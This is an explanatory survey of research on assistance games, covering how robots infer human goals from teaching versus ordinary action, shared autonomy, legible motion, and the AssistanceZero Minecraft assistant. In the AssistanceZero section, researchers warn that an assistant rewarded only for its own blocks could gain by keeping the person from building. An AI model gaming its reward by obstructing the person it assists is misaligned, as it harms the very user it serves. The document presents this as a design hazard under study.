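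A standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm learned the reward better from people showing the task than from people simply doing it, even though the loops in the showing demonstrations look inefficient. The algorithm can infer that a colour is probably safe when a person keeps stepping on it, without modelling that person as a teacher.

*Communication in Action* reports a similar result for human observers. The odds that they judged a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high when they watched a demonstrator who was showing. Most of the benefit came from the demonstrator's choice of path, since telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14.

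### Is the person teaching or just acting?

A designer still has to decide how the robot should interpret people. A literal robot assumes that people act only to complete the task, while a pragmatic robot assumes that they are trying to teach a literal robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asks which assumption does less harm when it is wrong.

In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. When grass is allowed, someone just walking picks either surface with equal probability, but a teacher always picks grass. Suppose grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden at first, and the person walks on the pavement. A literal robot then assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed, while a pragmatic robot concludes that it is forbidden. If the person was a teacher, the literal robot is too cautious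 but still guesses correctly. If they were just walking, the pragmatic robot is certain without good evidence and has no reason to ask.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. A teaching person with a pragmatic robot.
2. A teaching person with a literal robot.
3. A person just acting, with a literal robot.
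4. A person just acting, with a pragmatic robot.

The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so the first pairing ranks above the second. Teaching helps a literal robot at least as much as just acting does, so the second ranks above the third. The literal robot is the best partner for someone just acting, so the third ranks above the fourth. The worse of the two mismatches is therefore a pragmatic robot paired with someone who is just acting.

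They then ran both robots on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just acting than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant.

One reason may be that teachers don't all teach the way the model assumes. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a mixed model of people, which fitted their paths much better,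 did not improve its inferences.

### The case for expecting a message

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, show how much pragmatic reasoning could help a robot in a simulated kitchen. In one example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot infers that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added it. With four recipes and fairly rational people, a pragmatic robot paired with a person who teaches made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot paired with an ordinary expert. With very erratic people, the figures were 29% and 24%. Both pairs were well matched, so these results don't show how much worse a mismatched pair would do.

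Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a literal robot can leave the person unable to correct it. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one block before the robot adds another. The finished shape can be either an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a shape that needs both at the side.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 75% for the L. Someone who wants the L can begin with either block, while someone who wants the other shape has to begin at the side. A side block therefore doubles the odds of the other shape, raising its probability from 25% to 40%. The literal robot still puts its block on top and completes the L. It also completes the L if the person begins on top. Whenever the robot starts with a probability above two thirds for the L, the person cannot get the other shape,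 however rational the robot assumes them to be.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the L would begin on top, since that can't be mistaken for anything else. It therefore takes a side block as a request for the other shape. If three people in four want the L, the robots complete the right shape this often:

| Robot | Person chooses the first block as a signal | Person ignores the robot's uncertainty |
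|---|---|---|
| Literal | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic | 100% | 62.5% |

These figures fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the ranking doesn't settle which robot a designer should choose. The literal robot has the better worst case, while the pragmatic one does better on average if more than a third of people signal. If the two shapes were equally common, the robots would behave identically.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's strongest point is that a pragmatic robot gives people more control. Someone who wants an L and gets the wrong shape from a pragmatic robot can learn to begin on top next time, whereas someone who wants the other shape from the literal robot can learn nothing useful. This seems a good reason to build a pragmatic robot for a regular user, but a weaker one for a robot that meets strangers in a corridor. Their guarantee also requires that every goal have its own signal, which the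 person can give without making the task go worse, and they did not test people.

### Help that changes the evidence

When a robot helps during a task, it also changes the behaviour it learns from. Suppose someone crosses the workshop in a powered wheelchair that combines their joystick commands with its own. The chair assigns a 50% probability to each of two possible goals, the workbench and the door, and then drifts one square to the left. If it counts that step as the person's choice, the probability of the workbench rises to 88% at β = 1 and the chair steers left more firmly, even though the person has provided no new evidence.

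*Legible Shared Autonomy* avoids this by updating only on the joystick commands. But those commands also depend on the robot's help. People push against help they don't want, and let go when they are happy with it or have given up. The paper's model predicts the user's command from the position and the goal alone, so it can't distinguish these cases. When the user lets go, the robot takes full control.

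The same loop can affect longer-term preferences. If an app keeps recommending route C, the cyclist will probably take it more often, and the app may treat those trips as evidence that they like it. The problem is worse when the cyclist is still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Chan and colleagues that modelled a robot assisting such a person but did not try to infer the person's reward.

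In shared control, a user who can't tell which of two nearby objects the robot is reaching for has to keep steering. To make this clear, *Legible Shared Autonomy* scores each possible robot movement a by

λ × log[P(a | inferred goal) / P(a | most easily confused alternative)] + progress towards the inferred goal

The probabilities come from the model of how a user would steer. With λ at 0, the robot simply helps efficiently. The user supplies 60% of the combined command at first and as little as 20% once the robot is confident and close to the object.

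Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two objects close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused for them to report what they thought the robot had inferred.

| λ | Said the robot understood them | Named the inferred object correctly | Intuitiveness (1–10) | Collaboration (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

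Without legible motion, people named the object about as accurately as by guessing. Ratings of collaboration stopped rising after the middle setting, and some participants found the robot too assertive at the highest.

Fifteen other people steered a real robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible motion, their average joystick input fell by 27%, while the time per reach rose by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. This is probably a good trade for someone who finds a joystick tiring.

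The study did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, although the method was partly meant to help users notice mistakes. If the robot usually inferred the right object, people could have done well on both questions by trusting it. When a robot moves assertively towards the wrong object, people might notice the mistake more easily but also find the robot harder to overrule.

### Assistance games with many goals

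Most tests of assistance games have used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a test with more than 10^400. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 for each mistake.

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, largely failed. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such an assistant could gain by keeping the person from building.

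AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best version of PPO built 7%. AssistanceZero also reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

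The assistant also needed a realistic model of the person to train with. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of a house. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward had finished at least 99%, and the best of those trained only to imitate recorded players had finished 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 75%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant.

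In a study with real players, participants needed significantly fewer actions with that assistant than when building alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person removed one extra block, it removed the rest. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper.

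This is good evidence that a machine can help while uncertain about a complicated goal, but weaker evidence about mutual reasoning, because the simulated person never planned around the assistant's beliefs. Some of the recorded players had worked with a human helper, so the model may have learned a little teaching behaviour from them.

In many settings the assistant could simply ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to language-model assistants and includes the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. In the block example, the literal robot has a 40% chance of building the wrong shape after a side block, so it should ask a question when doing so would burden the user less than 40% as much as the wrong shape would.

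### Where mutual modelling breaks down

The person and the robot may reason about each other to different depths. Suppose the workshop robot is pragmatic, meaning it expects people to signal, and its list of goals includes the sink straight ahead. Someone going to the workbench takes three steps straight ahead before turning, without thinking about the robot. A literal observer would give the sink a probability of 68%. The pragmatic robot gives it a higher one, because a person signalling the workbench would have stepped left by now.

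In principle, the person could also reason about a pragmatic robot, the robot could reason about that person, and so on without end. Fisac and colleagues avoid this regress by looking for a stable pair, in which the person's choices and the robot's interpretation of them fit each other. A real person may stop reasoning well before that point.

There can also be several stable pairs of policies. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Matching the colours is the obvious convention, but the opposite one works just as well if both sides expect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume for their best pair of policies that the players have agreed on such conventions beforehand, and leave open how a person and a robot would reach that agreement.

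A teacher and a learner may perceive different things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that this mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. For example, a robot whose camera can't distinguish red from brown can't use the instruction "Take the red one", but it may still be able to follow the person's hand.

Solving the cooperative game also takes a lot of computation. At each planning step, the original method has to consider every rule that assigns the person an action for each possible goal. With four actions for each player and ten goals, there are 4¹⁰ such rules, which makes about 4.2 million combinations with the robot's actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this to the robot's four actions.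 Because the person already knows the goal, the planner can calculate their best response to each robot plan directly. The method also works for a Boltzmann-rational person.

The robot still has to plan for every belief it might come to hold, and this quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. When the goal could be any of 10^400 possible houses, nobody can list them all. Laidlaw and colleagues could work at that scale only by approximating the assistant's beliefs and leaving out the person's reasoning about those beliefs.
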